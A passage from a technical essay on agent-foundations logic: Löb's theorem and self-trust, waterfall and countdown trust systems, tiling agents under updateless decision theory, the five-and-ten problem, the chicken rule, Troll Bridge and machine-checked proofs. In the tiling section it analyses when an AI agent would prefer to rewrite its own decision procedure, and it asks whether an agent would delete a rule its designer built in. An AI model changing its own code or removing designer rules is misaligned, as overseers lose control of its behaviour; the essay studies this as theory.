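Changing the provability predicate is less promising. Löb's theorem fails for Rosser's predicate, but for any predicate □ that satisfies D1, a system that trusts every sentence, meaning it proves □φ → φ for every φ, is inconsistent. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬□L. Trust gives □L → L, and L implies ¬□L, so □L implies ¬□L. The system therefore proves ¬□L, and hence L. By D1 it then proves □L, which contradicts ¬□L.

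Richard Montague proved a theorem of this kind in 1963. It applies whether the predicate is read as "provable", "necessary" or "known", and it doesn't use D2 or D3. Löb's theorem needs all three conditions because it proves a stronger result, that the agent can prove its reasoning is trustworthy about a given sentence only if it can prove that sentence.

### A different system for each successor

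The parent can avoid Löb's theorem by giving its successor a weaker system. Each level of the PA+n tower adds only an axiom that the level below is consistent, but a similar tower can give each level the axiom "if the level below proves P, then P" for every P. Because the system gets weaker with each generation, an agent on level 5 can approve only five generations of successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next. Weaver reports that they found two such constructions in which no agent's system falls below a fixed strength. He calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

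One such construction is called a waterfall. Let Tₙ be PA plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC, and Tₙ₊₁ proves P, then P." Tₙ can check all the numbers up to n, so if ZFC is consistent, Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Each agent in the infinite sequence can therefore trust the next.

If ZFC is consistent, so is every Tₙ. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC has a model in which some nonstandard number c codes a contradiction. In that model, the extra axioms of T_c are trivially true because their condition fails. The extra axioms of the system before it are therefore true, and so on down to T₀. A real contradiction in any Tₙ would also appear in the model, so no Tₙ contains one.

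However, every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let Sₙ be Tₙ plus "ZFC is consistent". Sₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not refute the consistency of ZFC, which means that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each Sₙ therefore proves the sentence C, "some Sₘ is consistent". PA can verify this, so PA plus C proves that some consistent system contains PA and proves C, and hence proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA plus C is inconsistent, so PA refutes C. But Sₙ contains PA and proves C, so Sₙ is inconsistent, and Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

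So if ZFC is consistent, these systems are not Σ1-sound, and the agents can fail to achieve their goals. Suppose they want somebody to eventually press a button, and each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. The agent using Tₙ reasons that the next agent will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later one will. Because it trusts Tₙ₊₁, it concludes that somebody will press the button in either case, so it doesn't press it. If every agent has enough time to find this short proof, nobody ever presses the button.

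The agents in the waterfall thus no longer share a system, but the approach is reliable only for some goals. We can still trust their proofs that a harmful event will never happen, provided a finite calculation could detect that event, but not their proofs that something will eventually happen.

### Trust with a countdown

A parametric approach uses the same system for all the agents and weakens the trust axiom. One version, T, adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For every formula P, T has the axiom "if κ > 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1)".

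Suppose each agent acts only if T proves that no harm will occur during the next κ steps, starting with the current one. The parent wants to use the current step to build a successor. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the parent checks that building the successor is harmless. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof that the κ steps after this one are safe. By the trust axiom, the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe. Together with the current step, that makes κ safe steps, as the rule requires. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument.

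If PA is sound, T's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the trust axioms are trivially true. If all the theorems are true when κ is k, then the trust axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and so are the theorems. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the agents stay safe for any number of steps, provided their other assumptions about the world are true, but the agents cannot conclude this themselves. T cannot even include κ > 0 as an axiom, because the trust axiom would then give □P → P for every sentence P without κ, and Löb's theorem would make T inconsistent.

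The countdown also prevents the agents from putting off the button forever. "Somebody presses the button within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so T cannot prove it, and the agents therefore cannot use this rule to pursue the goal at all. The parametric system suits goals of avoiding something, and it depends on κ being large enough, which the agents cannot prove.

### From "true" to "assertible"

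Weaver replaces truth with assertibility, the property of having a perfect rational justification, and writes ■A for "A is assertible". His axioms include A → ■A, which he calls capture, and the rule that B is assertible if both A and A → B are. They leave out "release", ■A → A. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain ■.

The liar paradox then does not make the system inconsistent. Let L be equivalent to ¬■L. The system derives ¬■L from L, and also ■L by capture, so it refutes L. It then proves ■¬L, but it cannot derive ¬■L from this, which would be a contradiction.

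Weaver starts with a system S that extends PA and adds these axioms, plus one stating that all the main axioms are assertible. The new system can prove, line by line, that every line of any proof is assertible, so it proves a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. To make this useful, Weaver adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, ■A does too. A machine that learns that its assistant has proved A can then act at once.

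The rule also solves two harder problems. A machine may prove A ∨ □A without being able to prove A or □A. It may also prove that every instance of a general claim is provable without being able to prove the claim itself. Weaver's axioms turn each of these theorems into a statement that the required sentence is assertible, whereas allowing □A to stand in for A would not help in either case.

The action rule is a new premise that the designer supplies and the machine does not prove. Weaver justifies it by reasoning from outside the system. If S is sound, the new system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. It is not enough for S to be consistent. If S is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the new system proves ■(0 = 1). It then proves that every sentence is assertible, so the rule permits every action that the machine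 has any conditions for.

The machine knows that all its theorems are assertible, but it cannot conclude from this that they are true. Weaver notes that any model of S becomes a model of the new system if ■, the assertibility predicate, holds of everything. The machine therefore cannot rule out that "0 = 1" is assertible.

Approving a successor that can act is harder, because the parent has to accept all the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's solution uses an infinite decreasing sequence of numbers, κ₁ > κ₂ > κ₃ > …. The first agent acts if it can prove that doing so makes it assertible, κ₁ times over, that the goal is achieved. The second needs only κ₂ layers, and trusting its proof adds the missing layer. Any finite part of the sequence can consist of ordinary whole numbers, but the whole sequence cannot, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever.

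Weaver assumes that his two theorems carry over to this system. Even if they do, the agents could delay forever, because building the next agent counts as an action. Each agent can satisfy its rule by building another, while none works on the goal. His more cautious proposal is to forbid the second agent from acting and use it only to prove theorems.

### Trust as a belief outside the logic

Another response to the obstacle is that an agent can trust its logic without proving it reliable. An agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that its logic is reliable, and it could extend the same trust to proofs in that logic from any source.

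This describes how mathematicians use each other's results, but it does not specify a different agent. If the belief doesn't affect what the agent does, the agent still lacks the premise it needs to approve a successor. If it does, one can describe the agent as using a larger system, S plus "S is sound". Such an agent can trust a successor that reasons in S, but not one that also holds the belief and acts on it. If the belief were extended to cover the larger system, including the belief itself, the agent's own system would include □P → P and be inconsistent.

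The successor does not need the belief if it only has to produce valid proofs in S, as a theorem-proving assistant does. But if it also has to approve successors of its own, it needs the belief for the same reason its parent did. The proposal therefore gives up trust as a theorem but, like the finite tower, assumes that each generation can manage with less trust than the one before.

### Trust without proof

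An agent could also act on high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Condition D2 fails. Suppose □ means "has probability at least 0.9". If A → B and A each have probability 0.9, B may have probability only 0.8. Each use of modus ponens can lower the probability, so the proof of Löb's theorem fails.

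An agent that avoids the theorem still needs a reason to trust its successor, and Armstrong did not derive one. Even the assignment P from the 2013 draft on probabilistic truth gives probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and that a version of its reflection principle holds. Showing that an agent can trust its own probabilistic reasoning therefore requires a separate proof.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed looking for a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. They thought it plausible that such an estimator could trust its own estimates, but did not prove it. Their proposal drops proof as the standard for trust, but assumes instead that a suitable estimator exists.

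### Do standard logics of knowledge become inconsistent?

Philosophers and game theorists often model knowledge with the logic S4 or the stronger S5, and belief with KD45. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that all three become inconsistent for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Here KA means "the agent knows A" and BA means "the agent believes A". In each logic, the operator satisfies the counterparts of D1 to D3. Löb's theorem then follows if one adds the sentence ψ ↔ (Kψ → A) for every A, or the same sentence with B in place of K.

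In S4 and S5, KA → A is an axiom, so Löb's theorem gives KA for every A, and hence A. KD45 has no such axiom, but it has ¬B⊥, meaning that the agent does not believe a contradiction. Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, as in the second incompleteness theorem.

The result depends entirely on the added sentences. If we read both KA and BA as "A is true", all the axioms and rules of the three logics are correct, so the logics are consistent. On this reading, D ↔ ¬KD becomes D ↔ ¬D, which is false for every D. So without the added sentences, no formula in these logics is provably equivalent to the claim that the agent does not know it, or to the claim that the agent does not believe it.

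The preprint argues that the logics are unsuitable for human-like agents because they leave out sentences such as "I do not know this sentence", which people can understand and advanced artificial agents will too. It adds that game theorists already use self-reference to define common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge.

The first argument has some force, but the second does not establish what the preprint needs. The definition of common knowledge is harmless because it contains no denial that anyone knows anything, so it is satisfied if "known" and "common knowledge" both mean "true". Accepting it does not commit anyone to sentences like D. A defender of S5 can also grant that people understand D but reply that the axioms were meant only for sentences about ordinary facts and what people know of them.

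The preprint proposes two weaker logics, in which an agent that believes something does not automatically believe that it believes it, and an agent that knows something does not automatically know that it knows it. Without this counterpart of D3, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails, and the preprint calls both logics "Löb-safe". In the first, an agent believes A only if it does not believe that it fails to know A. The second requires only that the agent does not know that it fails to know A.

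The proposed logics are not safe from Montague's argument. Both keep the truth axiom, KA → A, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. If one adds the sentence D ↔ ¬KD, the truth axiom gives ¬KD, so D is a theorem. By the rule, KD is also a theorem, which is a contradiction. The preprint uses the belief version of D as an example of a reflective sentence and states that one could "just as easily" use knowledge. A logic of knowledge that includes such sentences has to restrict either the truth axiom or the rule. The logics' belief operator is not open to this argument, because beliefs need not be true.

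### Agents with no reason to change themselves

More recent research is about whether an agent would want to modify its successor, instead of whether it can prove the successor reliable. Demski and colleagues define trust to mean that one decision-maker would not prefer to modify another, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them has no motive to change them later, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

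The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. A policy is a table that gives an action for each possible observation. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once, while an agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each entry separately, without knowing the others.

For UDT 1.1, the theorem needs only the fairness assumption that utility depends on the agent's outward behavior, not on how the agent produces it. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that behaves the same way without it. Without fairness, the environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to trust one of its decisions when making another.

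An example shows that UDT 1.0 needs a further assumption. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives probability r to choosing red the other time, red is worth 5r dollars and green 10(1 − r), so it chooses red whenever r is above 2/3. If the first choice also lets the agent press green and rewire itself to press green again, that option is worth $10 for certain, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself.

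Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then so is each of its entries. This assumption does nearly all the work. The third theorem replaces it with five more specific premises:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one entry, for a different observation, and cannot trigger another modification.
- Forcing an entry to have a certain action is worth the same as already having that action there.
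- The agent is certain that the best action for one entry considered alone is also the best when it chooses the other entry well.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions result.
- The agent expects whichever action its calculation picks to be worth at least as much as the true maximum.

Under these premises, the theorem shows that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. It may still be indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out self-modification. The agent must also give every action it compares a probability above zero, because the calculation uses expected utilities conditional on those actions.

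Demski and colleagues single out the last premise on the list as too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call all three results mathematical sketches, and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could support a more realistic theorem. Demski has continued in this direction. MATS's *Abram Demski* page describes a project to study when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing progress in AI.

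An undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the chess premise. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The manuscript argues that for a certain kind of learning agent, these errors average out to zero over time. The argument still needs other assumptions, such as statistical independence between the agent's choices after different observations, or a substitute for it.

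Even if the proof is correct, an average error that goes to zero is a weak guarantee. Suppose the agent makes an error of size 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has made 20 errors, so the average is only 0.00002, but it will keep making them forever. If the agent strictly preferred to rewrite itself at one of those steps, it might do so permanently, and the theorem would no longer describe it.

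*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines how proposed changes to an agent can be verified. It uses fixed-point constructions related to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. Suppose a verifier is meant to approve new programs that improve on the current agent and reject all others. Someone then proposes a program that runs the verifier on its own code, and performs worse than the current agent if approved and better if rejected. Either verdict would be wrong, so the verifier can avoid approving bad changes only by sometimes rejecting good ones or failing to reach a verdict.

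## Does a proof about an action show what the action would cause?

FairBot and PrudentBot each follow a fixed rule for one game. A more general agent would read the code of any situation it faces, prove statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and take the action with the highest payoff. This design assumes that such statements describe what each action would cause.

In PA, however, "if A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. If the agent doesn't take an action, every conditional about taking it is true, whatever payoff it mentions. So if PA is sound, the agent can rely on the conditional about the action it takes. But it chose that action by comparing this conditional with ones about the actions it rejected. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* gives that name to low valuations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

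### The five-and-ten problem

Benson-Tilsen (2014) works through the standard example in *UDT with Known Search Order*. An agent can take $5 or $10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It knows its own code and its environment's code. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff.

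Suppose the agent checks $5 first when it evaluates taking the 5, and $0 first when it evaluates taking the 10. Let F be "the agent takes the 5" and T be "the agent takes the 10". Each line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem of PA | What the line uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F → the payoff is 5 | the environment's code |
| 2 | the agent records 5 for taking the 5 | line 1, D1 and the search order |
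| 3 | F → ¬T | the agent takes only one action |
| 4 | □F → □¬T | line 3, D1 and D2 |
| 5 | □F → □(T → the payoff is 0) | line 4, D1 and D2, since a false condition implies anything |
| 6 | □F → the agent records 0 for taking the 10 | line 5 and the search order |
| 7 | □F → F | lines 2 and 6 and the agent's rule |
| 8 | F | line 7 and Löb's theorem |

So PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and therefore proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The agent finds this proof and takes the 5, which makes the conditional true. Benson-Tilsen appeals to the soundness of PA to conclude that the agent takes the 5, but the argument doesn't need that assumption, for the same reason as with FairBot.

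The argument needs lines 2 and 6, which depend on the search order. PA also proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10", so the agent goes wrong only if it reaches the spurious statement first. PA can complete the proof only if it can prove that this happens. Benson-Tilsen's general theorem shows that, with these two actions, the agent takes the 5 whenever the first payoff it checks for the 10 is below both $5 and the first payoff it checks for the 5. If it starts with $0 for both, the result depends on how it breaks ties. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the 10 makes the right choice, but it does so because of a spurious proof that if it takes the 5, it gets $0.

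A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the argument confuses "provable" with "found by this particular search". This is true of versions that don't specify the search, but the argument does work for some searches, even without an oracle. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program gives the agent a proof. The agent checks it and, if it is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The program searches for a proof of this statement, X: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

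Checking that proofs are valid therefore doesn't help, because the spurious proof of X is valid. Searching for the shortest proof can also fail. If the environment runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, the natural proof that the 10 is better gets longer, but the spurious proof can ignore the calculation, so it stays about the same length.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed the usual repair, and Slepnev (2011) wrote it up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. It is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its proof system S proves that it will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once.

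Suppose S proved "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". S also proves that the agent gets 10 if it takes the 10, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so what S proved would be false. If S is sound, this never happens, so the only payoffs the agent can prove are the real ones, and it takes the 10.

The post first stated that a violation would make S inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Consistency is necessary, since an agent with an inconsistent system takes whichever action it checks first. But it isn't enough. Let S be PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and let the agent check the 10 first:

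1. S proves that S is inconsistent, and hence that S proves ¬T.
2. S therefore proves that the chicken rule makes the agent take the 10, so S proves ¬F.
3. S is in fact consistent, so it doesn't prove ¬T as well, and the agent's first check finds nothing.
4. The second check finds the proof of ¬F, so the agent takes the 5.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule never triggers exactly when S does not prove its own inconsistency. If S proved ¬F, it could verify this and would conclude that the agent takes the 5 unless the earlier check had succeeded. To avoid contradicting itself, S would also have to prove that the earlier check succeeded. It would then prove that it proves both ¬T and ¬F, and therefore that it is inconsistent. Σ1-soundness is enough to rule this out, so the repair does not require full soundness.

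Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could delete it. He nevertheless proves that the kind of agent he studies needs something like it. If a designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an agent that proved it would not take some action would record the highest payoff for that action.

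### What the optimality results assume

Modal UDT is a version of updateless decision theory in which a GL formula determines the agent's action. The agent takes an action that provably leads to the best outcome if there is one, otherwise one that provably leads to the second best, and so on. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens an earlier theorem, which showed that for every decision problem of a certain kind, one can add an axiom to PA that lets modal UDT get the best outcome available. The post shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets.

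These theorems cover problems in which PA proves that the outcome depends only on what the agent does. They do not cover problems in which a predictor rewards the agent if the predictor finds a proof of what the agent will do, because the reward depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what the agent does.

The designer also has to choose the added axiom, and it has to be true. The simplest choice lists the outcome of each action, which amounts to giving the agent the answer. A less suspicious choice is the consistency axiom of PA+n for a large enough n, since the facts about outcomes reduce to combinations of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. But no single n is large enough for every problem. For any fixed version of modal UDT, one can build a problem that calculates what this version would do and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else. A version with a stronger axiom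 can solve that problem, but one can then build another that it can't solve. The theorems therefore let the designer see the problem before choosing the agent's axioms.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule prevents an agent from rejecting an action because it has proved that it won't take that action. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent rejects an action without such a proof, and the conditional it relies on still seems wrong. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. But if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

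Suppose an agent crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let C be "the agent crosses", G be "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", and D be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

| Line | Theorem of PA | What the line uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ↔ □G | the agent's rule |
| 2 | (□D ∧ C) → □¬C | line 1, D1 and D2, since it can't get both payoffs |
| 3 | C → □C | line 1, D1, D2 and D3 |
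| 4 | (□D ∧ C) → □⊥ | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | (C ∧ □⊥) → the payoff is −10 | the troll's rule |
| 6 | □D → D | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | D | line 6 and Löb's theorem |

PA therefore proves that crossing leads to disaster. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove G, so the agent does not cross.

*Troll Bridge* first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter pointed out that this is invalid in general, because A → (□B → B) doesn't imply A → B. The table avoids the problem by proving □D → D outright. The post also skipped the step to the inconsistency of PA, which another commenter supplied. The original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and reaches its conclusion through the second incompleteness theorem. If the agent crosses, PA has proved that crossing is safe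 and that the agent crosses, so PA has proved its own consistency and must be inconsistent.

For this agent, C is provably equivalent to □⊥, meaning that the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute □⊥, so it can't prove that the agent won't cross. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, PA could prove "if I take the 10, I get 0" because it refuted the condition. Because PA can't refute C, a rule that excludes only conditionals with refutable conditions would not exclude D.

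The agent can cross safely if it searches for proofs in a stronger system, PA+1, where "if I cross, I get 10" follows directly from the axiom that PA is consistent. This agrees with the optimality theorem, since the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fixed fact about PA. But the troll is meant to punish agents that cross because their own reasoning is faulty. If the troll instead checks the consistency of PA+1, it stops the new agent in the same way.

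### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Several people who replied to Demski's post thought the agent reasons correctly. It acts only on proof and can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it would cross only if its logic were inconsistent. An observer who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should therefore expect an explosion. Demski accepts that a proof-based agent can't cross, but objects to its reason. He thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

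He illustrates the objection with chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the mate, and that the move is therefore bad. In the exchange that followed, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad. He still rejects the circular case, in which the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after making it. It is harder to settle whether the proof about the bridge is circular in this way, because Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if this were provable, it would be true" into a proof of the statement itself.

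His stronger case is an agent that weighs risks and gives probability 1 to everything provable. It takes the action with the higher expected payoff, with one exception: if it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses. This exception is the chicken rule for probabilities, and the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of it. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to destruction. The agent is then certain of this, so it would cross only because of the exception, and the troll would destroy the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing leads to destruction.

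The agent refuses to cross however small the loss is. Suppose it loses only 0.000001 if the bridge is destroyed, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it would cross for the bad reason. Crossing would then have an expected value of about 9.9, but the agent stays put and gets 0. This refusal is hard to defend, because the agent could have accepted the risk but instead reasoned its way to certainty that crossing would destroy the bridge.

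This version assumes that the agent's probabilities respect every proof. A commenter noted that a limited agent may not have found the relevant proof by the time it must choose. If □ means "the agent finds a proof", Löb's theorem in its usual form may not apply. Demski answered that Critch's bounded theorem should cover this case under extra assumptions, but he did not write out the proof. He also states that a logical inductor that sometimes explores at random could cross safely for a long time, then stop crossing permanently when it finds the argument. He omits that proof too, so the result for learning agents is a conjecture for anyone who has not worked it out. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule, which is why Demski lets the troll punish exploration too.

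### Logic, decision rule or causal reading?

If refusing is a mistake, the agent's strict respect for logic might be to blame. An agent whose beliefs follow proofs only loosely might never become certain of D. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski finds this solution unprincipled because making such an agent's beliefs more accurate would make its decisions worse. Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski replied that the agent would need a way to decide when to stop, and that the proof is so short that the agent may already have found it.

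The fault more plausibly lies in the decision rule. Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default when it finds no useful proof. If it crosses by default, crossing no longer shows that PA proved anything, and line 1 of the table fails. Demski's reply is to change the troll so that it also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses by default. This restores the argument, but the troll is then designed around one agent's code. The chicken rule raises the same difficulty. Without it (or a search order with the same effect), agents act on spurious proofs in problems as simple as five-and-ten, but a troll can punish agents that have it. Five-and-ten doesn't require a hostile environment, so a designer who had to choose would have more reason to keep the rule.

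The remaining possible error is using "if I cross, I get −10" to predict the effect of crossing. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* locates the fault in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". This step is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause, because the search causes the crossing. When people ask what an action would cause, they normally hold the action's own causes fixed.

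Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard case in decision theory (also discussed in Casper (2020), *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*). Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, advises against smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Causal decision theory considers only what smoking causes, so it recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. Similarly to the evidential case, the agent at the bridge treats crossing as evidence that its logic is broken.

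A causal rule would let the agent cross. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes judging an option by how likely it is to turn out well in possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not affect. No decision affects whether PA is consistent, and if it is consistent, crossing yields 10.

Applying such a rule to a program is difficult because the program's output is itself a mathematical fact. If the code implies that the agent stays, then "the agent crosses" contradicts arithmetic, so no possible world has the same code and arithmetic but a different output. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of "counterpossibles", conditionals whose "if" clause is logically impossible. They treat proof search as one attempt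 at such a theory. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that the founders of functional decision theory, a rival to evidential and causal decision theory, admit that they lack a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

Demski (2021) tries to do without a single correct theory of counterpossibles. The agent would have separate estimates of what each action would cause, learned from experience rather than calculated from what it can prove. He argues that in real situations these estimates should match the agent's ordinary conditional expectations, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But they need not match inside a hypothetical argument. Under the supposition that D is provable, the agent could still estimate that crossing is worth 10, and cross. The supposition would then no longer lead to disaster,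 so □D → D would have no proof and Löb's theorem would not apply. With D unproved, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also stay at 10, so the two estimates agree.

A troll could also punish any difference between the estimates. Demski answers that such a troll punishes everyone who does not reason by provable implication, so nobody should expect to cross and there is no dilemma. His proposal still assumes that some set of rules makes the two estimates converge in practice while letting them differ under the assumption that D is provable. He wrote that he had not yet constructed such a theory.

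## Has the proof been checked, and does any real agent fit it?

Demski's proposal for Troll Bridge is a sketch, and many other results about self-referential agents exist only as posts, drafts or preprints. How much to trust such a result depends first on who or what has checked the derivation. Even a correctly derived result applies to a real agent only if that agent satisfies the premises.

### Drafts, journals and outside reviewers

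Publishing a draft lets anyone object to it, which works well when the result attracts attention. Readers' objections led Nelson to withdraw his claim that PA is inconsistent, and forum readers found the misprint in the 2013 theorem on probabilistic truth. But if nobody objects to a draft, it may be only because nobody read it carefully.

Journals ask referees to read proofs, but referees rarely verify every line. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem was a preprint for three years before the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. Critch and colleagues restated it in 2022 and still left out a premise about the growth condition.

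Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, arranged a different kind of review in 2016 because it found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate. The review covered five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) reports that four of the funder's technical advisers and eight outside experts anonymously reviewed recent papers. Soares, who worked at MIRI, called the result a "very valuable record" of how experts responded.

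Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers thought MIRI's agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research. There was also a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Both judgments are about usefulness, so they would stand even if every proof in the papers were correct.

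### Löb's theorem and GL in proof assistants

Two of the 2014 modal agents paper's authors used a program to check their results. The program can catch an error in working out a particular match, but it cannot confirm a claim about infinitely many agents, such as the claim about slow FairBots, whose proof Barasz and colleagues omitted. It also works entirely in GL, so it does not check the claim that agents with limited proof search behave the same way.

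A proof assistant can check general theorems. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the rules.

In the proof assistant Isabelle, a locale is a block that can hold a theorem's premises. The locale in *Löb's Theorem*, from the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains D1, D2 and D3, and the premise that for each sentence φ there is a sentence provably equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". It also lists the requirements for the language and for the coding of formulas. Isabelle would reject any step that needed a further premise, so a reader can take this list as complete.

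The Isabelle version also uses two proof systems where textbooks usually have one. The box means provability in the stronger system, but the weaker system already proves D2 and D3. The file proves that if either system proves □φ → φ, that same system proves φ. According to a comment in the file, a variant assuming □φ → φ in the stronger system and concluding φ in the weaker one "seems impossible". It is impossible whenever the two systems differ, because if only the stronger system proves φ, that system also proves □φ → φ, but the weaker one doesn't prove φ.

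Isabelle has verified a conditional theorem. To apply it to PA, someone has to prove that PA satisfies every assumption in the locale, including D3.

Perini Brogi (2021), in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, used another proof assistant, HOL Light, to verify that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true on every finite frame of a certain kind. A frame is a set of points with arrows between them, and □A is true at a point if A is true at every point its arrows lead to. In these frames, no arrow leads from a point to itself, and if arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, one also leads from x to z. Barasz and colleagues use frames like these to calculate matches, and Solovay's proof starts from a frame on which a formula fails. The HOL Light proof does not cover Solovay's theorem about arithmetic.

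The work required about 120 preliminary lemmas about what GL proves. Textbooks usually only sketch these steps. Perini Brogi reports that careful checking revealed "unexpected formal subtleties" that led to different proof strategies.

Machine checks can also confirm a disputed proof. Valentini published a proof of cut elimination for GL, which states that any theorem of GL has a proof that uses no intermediate lemmas. Such proofs are easier to search for systematically. Becker and Sierra Miranda recount that critics claimed to have found a gap in Valentini's argument, and several authors published replacements. A machine-checked formalisation later showed that the original proof was correct.

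### The agents themselves in Lean

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper, formalises the agents too, using a proof assistant called Lean. It covers nine programs with limited proof search, which make 45 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. The researchers wrote the proofs of the outcomes by hand, and an automated system then reproved 40 of the 45 without help.

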